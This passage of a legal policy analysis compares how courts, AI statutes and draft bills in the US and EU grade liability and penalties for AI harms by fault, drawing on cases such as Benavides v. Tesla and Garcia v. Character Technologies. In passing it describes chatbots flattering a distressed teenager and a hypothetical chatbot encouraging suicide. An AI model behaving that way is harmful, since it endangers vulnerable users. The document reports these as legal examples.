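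Benavides's family sued in April 2021 and got a verdict in August 2025. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages might litigate for four years over a death and a serious injury, but probably not over $400,000 worth of fish. A base tier that requires such proof does not meet the proposal's first condition, that breach should be easy to establish.

### Inferring fault from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes that if an AI model has clearly malfunctioned, the jury should be allowed to find the developer negligent without expert testimony or any other evidence of what the developer did wrong.

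Ramakrishnan bases his approach on an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone is careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that obviously fail. One traditional version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which poorly suits an AI model that thousands of people use. Ramakrishnan prefers the version that requires only an accident of a kind that negligence ordinarily causes.

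He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. The refrigeration system would meet the second definition, since anyone who buys one expects it not to switch off the compressors while the store is full of fish.

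The case for this rests largely on a shortage of independent experts. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to testify have worked for the companies that make them, and may still own shares. Independent testing groups need the companies' permission to examine the models. A claimant with all the relevant documents may therefore still struggle to find someone to explain them to a jury.

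With the inference, liability would still require fault, and a developer with good test records could try to persuade the jury that it had been careful. The claimant would also have to prove that the carelessness caused the injury, which Weil considers a serious obstacle when the developer's fault was skipping a test. Ramakrishnan replies that judges already relax this requirement when a defendant's carelessness is clear. In failure-to-warn cases, for instance, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning.

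This reply is convincing for egregious cases, but it makes the outcome depend on how generous the judge is. Malfunction is also a poor guide when a criminal misuses a model that works as designed. A model that writes working malware on request has not obviously malfunctioned, so the claimant would again have to argue about what safeguards were reasonable.

### Europe's new base tier

The EU has enacted a stronger version of the malfunction inference in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

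The directive defines software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from its own update, or from its failure to supply a necessary security update.

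Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose its evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

Courts must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
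- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court must also presume causation. If the technology is so complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the claimant only needs to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

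The presumption about safety rules is especially relevant to tiered liability because it connects a duty based on conduct to one based on harm. If the law required refrigeration systems to pass a broken-sensor test, a missing test record could establish the defect without any comparison of failure rates.

However, the fish wholesaler could not use the directive, because it compensates only natural persons. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), loss of data, and damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes. The company that could not have known about its flaw has a further defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can remove this defence under certain conditions, so even the base tier will be stricter in some countries than in others.

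The directive has no higher tier of liability for recklessness or intent. A manufacturer that knew people would die owes the same compensation as one that made an honest mistake, and any heavier penalty has to come from regulators, prosecutors or national law.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. That presumption would have dealt with the causation problem Weil describes. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. A business that loses stock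 to a faulty AI system, or a job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm, must therefore rely on contracts, national negligence rules or other laws such as those on discrimination.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have no such definition, and product liability developed around physical goods. The leading case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. She sued for defective design and failure to warn, among other things.

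In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself, but not for claims that arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations. The app's failure to check users' ages is a defect in the app. A chatbot's habit of flattering a distressed user is harder to classify, because the developer's training produced the habit but the user encounters it only as words. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

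*Garcia* was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true. No other court has to follow the ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered the question.

Courts have ruled both ways on whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated certain features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge decided that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them proceed. Families have since brought similar suits over chatbots, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns the suicide of a 16-year-old. OpenAI has responded partly by disputing causation, alleging that he was already mentally ill. In 2026 Ramakrishnan still considered it unsettled whether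 AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would make AI a product by statute.

Whether AI counts as a product may matter less than the litigation suggests. Design and warning claims resemble negligence claims, so a claimant who loses on product status can often make nearly the same argument in negligence. Product status does give claimants the consumer-expectation test in states that use it, and lets them sue others in the chain of distribution. But product liability covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan argues that victims will need negligence law anyway if thieves steal a model from a developer's servers, or if a model causes damage while the company is using it internally.

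### The punitive tier and its limits

In Florida, as in California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence. The claimant must prove either intentional misconduct, meaning that the defendant knew its conduct was wrong and highly likely to cause injury, or gross negligence. Gross negligence is close to recklessness here, since the conduct must be so reckless or careless that it amounts to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. For car makers, the Florida Supreme Court has required a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter.

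The US Constitution limits the size of punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had repainted a damaged new car and sold it without telling the buyer, Ira Gore. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, and Alabama's highest court cut the punitive award to $2 million. The US Supreme Court held that the reduced award was still grossly excessive and set out three considerations: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the actual or potential harm to the claimant, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar misconduct.

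In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court made the comparison with harm more precise. State Farm had refused to settle claims against a customer, and he and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The justices declined to set a fixed maximum, but said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation went significantly beyond single digits. They added that the limit may be one to one when the compensation is already substantial. Utah's highest court then reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

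At a nine-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, the company whose head of product ignored the memo about the broken-sensor test could owe at most $3.6 million in punitive damages for the fish. Because the limit depends on the harm to the people who sue, a company that recklessly causes many small losses has little to fear from any one claim. The Court left some room for higher ratios where a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss.

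Legislators can influence the comparison with civil penalties. If an AI statute set a high civil penalty for reckless violations, lawyers defending a large punitive award could cite it as evidence that the legislature took such conduct seriously. A statute with only small penalties might make such an award harder to defend.

### What Tesla owes in *Benavides*

The jury in *Benavides* applied both tiers. It found the design or the warnings defective and set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that amount. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The punitive award was roughly 0.02 percent of Tesla's market value at the time,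 about a trillion dollars.

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer before the verdict to settle for $60 million. With only the base tier, refusing would have saved Tesla about $17 million before legal fees. The punitive award made the refusal very expensive.

The evidence for the punitive tier was mostly about what Tesla knew. In 2017, after investigating an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. In three months, McGee's car had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was not paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over,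 shifting into park and driving on. Bloom ruled before the trial that a jury could find that Tesla showed reckless disregard for life by refusing to restrict the system after the warning, given evidence that it was able to.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have filed a brief supporting Tesla.

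Part of the appeal is about arithmetic. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, but the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the award is well within the cap. Three times Tesla's share is $127.7 million. Tesla has also argued that the Constitution limits the punitive award to the size of its share. These are the main possible outcomes, leaving aside a new trial:

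| Outcome of the appeal | Tesla's share of compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages no higher than Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
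| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies point out that multiplying the full loss, rather than the defendant's share, could produce absurd results. A defendant only 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and up to $3 million in punitive damages. But the Supreme Court compares punitive damages with the harm the claimant suffered, and McGee's share of the fault did not make Angulo's injuries any smaller. A tiered AI statute that sets its higher penalties as multiples of the base should specify whether to multiply the full loss or the defendant's share, because AI accidents will often involve a developer, a deployer and a careless user.

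The larger dispute is whether a company that follows industry standards can be reckless. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about Autopilot, a Florida appeals court refused in February 2025 to allow a claim for punitive damages because the system was state of the art and met every industry and regulatory standard. Bloom distinguished that case because the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had evidence of what Tesla knew and of what a competitor had already done. The business groups argue that federal judges must follow *Banner*. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, a company in Florida could avoid punitive damages even if it knew that a common industry practice was dangerous and continued it.

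## Do the AI laws now in force grade penalties by fault?

The AI laws now in force mostly do not grade penalties by fault. In California, New York and the EU, the maximum penalty is the same whether a company broke a rule carelessly or on purpose. Texas punishes almost only people who meant to do wrong, and Italy lengthens prison sentences for criminals who use AI. None of these laws combines a no-fault duty with a heavier penalty for recklessness or intent. Colorado's 2026 law uses fault to divide responsibility between defendants rather than to set penalties.

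### The EU's fines depend on which rule was broken

Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets the fines for most companies that make, sell or use AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine depends on which rule the company broke and the company's size. It is either a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

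| Rule broken | Fixed amount or share of turnover | Maximum for a company with a €10 billion turnover | Maximum for a company with a €20 million turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on certain AI practices | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €1.4 million |
| Ordinary duties of makers, sellers and users | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €600,000 |
| Duty to give authorities correct information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €200,000 |

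Amendments in July 2026 extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, companies slightly too big to count as medium-sized, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of up to €35 million for a prohibited practice, but only up to €3 million for breaching an ordinary duty. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

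These levels correspond only roughly to fault. Suppose an employer uses call-centre software that detects workers' moods, and honestly but wrongly believes that the Act's safety exception covers it. The practice is prohibited, so the employer risks a fine of up to 7 percent of its turnover. A company that deliberately publishes a deepfake without labelling it risks a fine of up to 3 percent.

Fault affects the size of the fine but not the maximum, which stays at 3 percent even for a deliberate deepfake. Article 99 lists ten factors for authorities to consider when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. One is "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement"; others include the harm, the company's cooperation and what it gained. An authority could therefore fine the employer little or nothing for an honest mistake.

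*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, only if it finds that they broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The same condition applies if a provider withholds documents or refuses to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation. The maximum fine is the same for negligent and intentional breaches: €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, but the article does not mention intent again.

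Under Article 100 of the EU AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million. The fines go into the EU's general budget, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, so they probably deter mainly through embarrassment.

### The *Deutsche Wohnen* ruling

Article 99 does not specify whether an authority can fine a company that was not even negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the same question for data protection fines in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023).

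Deutsche Wohnen is a property company with about 163,000 homes. In 2017 Berlin's data protection authority asked it to delete tenants' records from an electronic archive because nobody could tell whether the company still needed them. The company replied that deletion was impossible for technical and legal reasons, and later said it would replace the archive. In 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million for what it considered an intentional infringement.

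A Berlin court rejected the fine because German law required the authority to trace the offence to a representative of the company. On appeal, a higher court asked the Court of Justice whether the authority had to identify such a person and whether it had to prove fault at all.

The Court of Justice held that the authority did not have to identify any individual. A company can be liable for an infringement by anyone acting on its behalf, not only by its management (Pingen, 2024, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*). But the authority did have to prove that the infringement was intentional or negligent.

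The data protection regulation does not explicitly require fault for a fine. Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU argued that each country was therefore free to allow fines without fault. The judges disagreed, partly because the regulation's list of factors for fines includes whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, and no factor suggests that a company could be liable without wrongdoing. The rule on fines for several linked infringements also refers only to those committed "intentionally or negligently". The judges also reasoned that the regulation was meant to apply equally across the EU, and that companies would compete on unequal terms if only some countries allowed fines without fault.

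Fault is easy to establish, however. A company is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not realise that it was breaking the law. Its managers need not have known about the conduct. Under this standard, the refrigeration company could still have been fined if its engineer had kept her test results to herself.

Proof of fault is also a poor guide to the size of the fine. In June 2026 a Berlin court upheld the penalty against Deutsche Wohnen but cut it by about 94 percent, to €900,000. The court credited the company for cooperating and working on a technical solution, according to Lauwereys (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*.

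### Could Europe still have a no-fault base tier?

The ruling interprets the data protection regulation, so it does not settle what Article 99 of the AI Act requires. A company could argue that the same reasoning applies, because both laws list the intentional or negligent character of the infringement as a factor and neither list mentions liability without wrongdoing. It would also be odd if authorities could fine a small firm without fault under Article 99 while the Commission had to prove negligence against the largest developers under Article 101.

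A government could reply that Article 99 does not require fault, because legislators wrote "intentionally or negligently" into Article 101 but left it out of Article 99. The judges in *Deutsche Wohnen* also stressed that data protection law does not let countries set the conditions for a fine, whereas Article 99 requires each country to lay down its own rules on penalties. This difference is a strong reason not to extend the ruling to Article 99 automatically. Still, an authority would be wise to prove negligence to help its fine survive an appeal.

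The EU could still enact a no-fault base tier in a new law. The judges wrote that legislators had not considered no-fault fines necessary, but did not suggest that legislators lacked the power to create them. In a 1990 case about lorry drivers' hours, the same court accepted a Danish law that fined employers regardless of fault. A new AI law would have to rule out a fault requirement explicitly, because judges may otherwise infer one from a mere list of factors.

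Requiring negligence would change little for a duty to do something definite. A company that has failed to file a compulsory report, for example, can hardly argue that it could not have known. The requirement would matter much more for a duty based on harm, because a careful company can still cause harm through a flaw that no test would have revealed.

Another option is for regulators to issue an order first and fine a company only if it disobeys. *Deutsche Wohnen* requires fault only for fines, not for the warnings, reprimands and orders that data protection authorities can also issue. A company that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, and by then it knows what the authority wants. The weakness is that the company pays no fine for damage it innocently caused before the order.

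### California and New York have a base tier without a higher one

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Their penalties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company can owe a penalty if it:

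- fails to publish or submit a required document, such as a framework for managing catastrophic risks;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about those risks or its handling of them;
- fails to follow its own framework.

California's penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also bases penalties on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither penalty provision mentions the company's state of mind. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and New York's law expressly rules out a private right of action.

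Both states had considered much larger penalties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million. New York cut both of its original maximums by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's governor signed the amendment in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

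For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The EU's maximum penalty for a model provider of any size is at least 3 percent of annual revenue.

A missing document is the easiest breach to prove, because the attorney general can look for it on the company's website. Under the New York State Senate's text, companies also face a separate penalty of $1,000 a day if they fail to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, or to correct false information in it.

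Failure to report an incident is harder to establish, because the deadline depends on what the developer knew. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. In New York, it has 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. The New York wording prevents a developer from gaining time by refusing to acknowledge an obvious incident. But a developer that never investigates may not learn enough for the deadline to apply.

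The state can prove a breach of the framework more easily when the company's promises in it are specific. As the California committee noted, SB 53 sets no particular standards for managing the risks and only requires developers to explain whether and how they do so. If a developer promises not to release any model that fails a cyberattack test and then releases one, the attorney general needs only the test result and the release date to prove the breach. If the developer promised "appropriate safeguards" instead, the parties would have to argue about what was appropriate. The laws therefore give developers a reason to make vague promises, although New York requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail".

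Independent evaluators could have checked whether companies keep these promises. Both states considered requiring them but removed the requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used independent evaluators.

Fault matters directly for false statements. A false statement does not break either law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so in practice this part of the base tier is close to a negligence rule. An honest but careless false statement and a deliberate lie are both violations, with the same maximum penalty. A judge might consider the lie more severe and impose a larger penalty, but neither law defines severity.

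Other laws may still impose heavier penalties. New York's act preserves existing rights and remedies, so someone injured by a reckless developer could still ask a jury for punitive damages.

### Texas requires intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main prohibitions depend on the developer's or deployer's intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes, or with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. A worse outcome for that group is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. A few duties need no proof of intent, such as the duty of state agencies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

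Suppose a company finds in testing that its chatbot encourages suicide in one out of 40 conversations with distressed users, but releases it anyway because fixing it would take months. This is reckless, but the company did not aim for anyone to die, so it has probably not violated the prohibition. The EU's ban on manipulative AI is somewhat broader because it covers subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

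Before suing, the Texas attorney general must notify the company and give it 60 days to cure the violation. If it doesn't, the penalty depends mainly on whether the violation could have been cured:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one;
- $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

Under TRAIGA, the lowest penalty for an incurable violation is more than six times the highest for a curable one, although both require the same intent. A company that deliberately built a discriminatory hiring tool could avoid any penalty by fixing it within 60 days and giving the attorney general the required written statement. The law also provides a defence for companies that discover a violation through their own testing. This could reward honest investigation, but it may be hard to reconcile with a prohibition on intentional wrongdoing.

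### Colorado divides fault between developers and deployers

Colorado's first AI Act used a negligence standard for algorithmic discrimination. According to Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, a company that met the act's requirements gained only a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Lyons argued that such laws favour large companies, which can afford the tests, audits and lawyers, and that existing discrimination law should apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

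Under the 2026 law that replaced the act, when a discrimination suit involves both a developer and a deployer, the court divides fault between them according to how much each contributed. The rule applies to suits under state antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

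Suppose a bank rejects loan applicants using a scoring tool from another company, and a court sets their damages at $100,000. If the tool's developer was 70 percent at fault and each defendant pays for its own share, the developer owes $70,000 and the bank $30,000. The split would be the same if both had acted deliberately instead of carelessly, as long as their shares of fault didn't change. This is because relative fault depends on how the defendants compare with each other, while an aggravated tier depends on whether a defendant's state of mind meets a fixed standard.

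People may also find it hard to divide fault when an AI system is involved. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in hypothetical accidents and assign percentages of fault. At first, 36 percent blamed the AI system. After the researchers explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. The experiment did not test discrimination suits or separate the developer from the deployer, so it does not show how Colorado juries will decide. It suggests that they may need clear instructions about what to do with the blame they would otherwise place on the software.

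### Italy punishes the criminal use of AI more heavily

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, amended the criminal code so that judges can increase a sentence by up to a third if the offender used AI in a way that made the crime more insidious, hindered the victim's or the state's defence, or worsened the consequences. For some crimes the law sets a higher range instead. Using deception to interfere with someone's political rights normally carries one to five years in prison, or two to six if the deception used AI. Rigging the price of unlisted securities also normally carries one to five years, or two to seven if the offender used AI.

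The law also made it an offence, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause a person unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-generated images, videos or voices of them without their consent. Italian law requires intent for serious crimes unless a statute provides otherwise, so carelessly sharing a convincing fake is not an offence under this provision.

These increases depend on whether the offender used AI, not on how blameworthy the offender was. A fraudster who used AI can receive a longer sentence than one who planned the same fraud just as carefully without it. The longer sentence may be justified if AI makes the fraud harder to resist, but it is not tiered liability in the proposal's sense.

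A mandate in the same law comes closer. It gave the government 12 months to write decrees that would, among other things, make it an offence to fail to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI. The failure would have to create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security. The mandate covers both intentional and negligent failures, so the decrees could set a higher sentence for intent. Prosecutors would still have to prove the danger and at least negligence, and the mandate itself creates no offence.

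### The laws sorted by tier

In this table, a fault tier is a penalty that requires proof of at least negligence.

| Type | Law | What the state or claimant must prove | What raises the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base tier only | California's SB 53 | A breach, with an exception for reasonable good-faith statements | Severity |
| Base tier only | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A breach, with the same exception | Severity; an earlier violation |
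| Base tier only, unless *Deutsche Wohnen* applies | EU AI Act, Article 99 | A breach | The rule broken and the company's size; intent can raise the fine only up to the maximum |
| Fault tier only | EU AI Act, Article 101 | A breach and at least negligence | Nature, gravity and duration |
| Fault tier only | Texas's TRAIGA (main prohibitions) | Intent, and failure to cure within 60 days | Whether the violation was curable; how long it continues |
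| Fault tier only | Italy's Law 132/2025 | A crime, normally with intent | Use of AI |
| Neither | Colorado's 2026 rule on dividing fault | Liability under antidiscrimination law | Nothing; a larger share of the fault can mean a larger share of the damages |
| Both | None of these | | |

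## Which tiers do the liability drafts of 2025 and 2026 contain?

American legislators and campaigners have drafted several rules that would go further than existing law. Some would make developers pay for harm however careful they were. Others would make them liable only if there was a defect or a lack of care. One Illinois bill would excuse developers for a catastrophe unless they caused it recklessly or on purpose.

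### Strict liability for catastrophes

The clearest example of strict liability alone is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures from July 2026. It would declare the development of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", a legal category that already carries strict liability for work such as blasting with explosives. The institute argues that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from frontier models. It also objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the models.

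The rule applies only to catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so 100 separate suicides in a year would count if one company's chatbots had caused them all. Under strict liability, a family suing over one of those deaths wouldn't have to argue about the developer's care, but to meet the threshold they would have to prove what caused the other 99, which would take a much longer argument.

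Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole loss from any one of them, who would then have to try to recover the others' shares. Companies that only use, resell or build on the model are exempt from the bill, but not from other laws. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. Courts would therefore have to decide what a developer could have foreseen, as they do in negligence cases.

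Both victims and the state attorney general could sue. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't define a violation, so a court would decide whether a disaster that killed 100 people was one violation or 100. Compensation would probably matter more than the penalty. The jury in *Benavides* set damages of $59 million for one death, and at that rate 100 deaths would cost $5.9 billion.

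The ARCH Act has no heavier penalty for recklessness. It leaves ordinary state claims intact, so a victim with proof that the developer consciously disregarded people's safety could still seek punitive damages through such a claim.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, a federal strict liability rule. The act would make AI developers easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes it as draft legislation, so it was not yet a formal bill.

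At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants developers to be liable for what they build, but argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Ohm partly agrees, since he thinks state tort law is flexible enough to cover many AI cases. Weil is less confident, and told Bloomberg that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable under current law.

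### Defects and reasonable care

The AI LEAD Act is a federal bill from the senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. They introduced it in September 2025, and Congress.wiki lists it as S. 2937. Under the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant could win by proving any of the following, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not:

- the developer designed the system without reasonable care;
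- the developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate warnings or instructions;
- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

In each case, the claimant must also prove that this caused the harm. The last two claims do not require proof of carelessness. Under the last, which the drafters call strict liability, the developer pays even if it "exercised all possible care", the American Law Institute's wording from 1965. But for a careless design claim, the bill follows the institute's 1998 version and requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". A claimant with no alternative design would presumably bring the strict liability claim instead, and judges would have to decide whether that avoids the requirement.

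Two provisions would make a defect easier to prove in a design case. If a system breaches an applicable safety law, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. The EU directive has a similar rule but lets the company rebut the presumption, whereas the Senate bill provides for no rebuttal. A jury could also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind and nothing else was the sole cause. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for malfunctions, but would have the jury infer carelessness.

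The bill may not let companies such as the fish wholesaler sue under these provisions. Its headings refer to harm to businesses, and it defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. But the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If the drafters meant to include companies, they should add them to that list.

A deployer is normally not liable just for using the system, but it is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. It may also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts. Intent therefore helps determine who pays under the bill, but it doesn't increase the amount.

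Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties. The bill sets no amount for them and does not link them to state of mind. It would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm had already happened, so companies could owe damages for systems they designed before the rule existed.

Durbin argues for the bill on the ground that the prospect of lawsuits will force companies to design for safety (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) responded that the courts in *Garcia* and *Raine* could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. The parties in *Garcia* have since settled, leaving that question unanswered, which somewhat strengthens Durbin's case for a statute.

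A second model bill for the states, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would declare frontier models to be products. Courts would keep using the existing categories of defect but would also consider a long list of factors, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how independent the developer's testers were, and how well the developer protected the model from theft. Following industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim that the model was defective. That would not overturn *Banner*, which was about punitive damages.

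Weighing so many factors takes much the same evidence as a negligence case. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring developers to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer cannot produce the records, the court may assume they would have counted against the developer. The bill also directs courts to consider whether the developer documented its decisions to release a model despite known risks. The head of product made such a decision by releasing the refrigeration system after reading the memo. A record of such a decision could help a claimant win punitive damages under state law, although the bill itself adds no penalty for recklessness.

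Both of the institute's bills exclude AI designed for a single, well-defined task, so neither would cover the refrigeration system if its model was built only for that job. If the company had instead built the system on a frontier developer's general model, the wholesaler could sue both the company and the developer under the product liability bill. That bill sets no minimum harm, so the loss of $400,000 of fish would be enough.

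Three senators are working on a separate federal bill with a duty of care: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September 2026, so its penalties are unknown. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the most advanced developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

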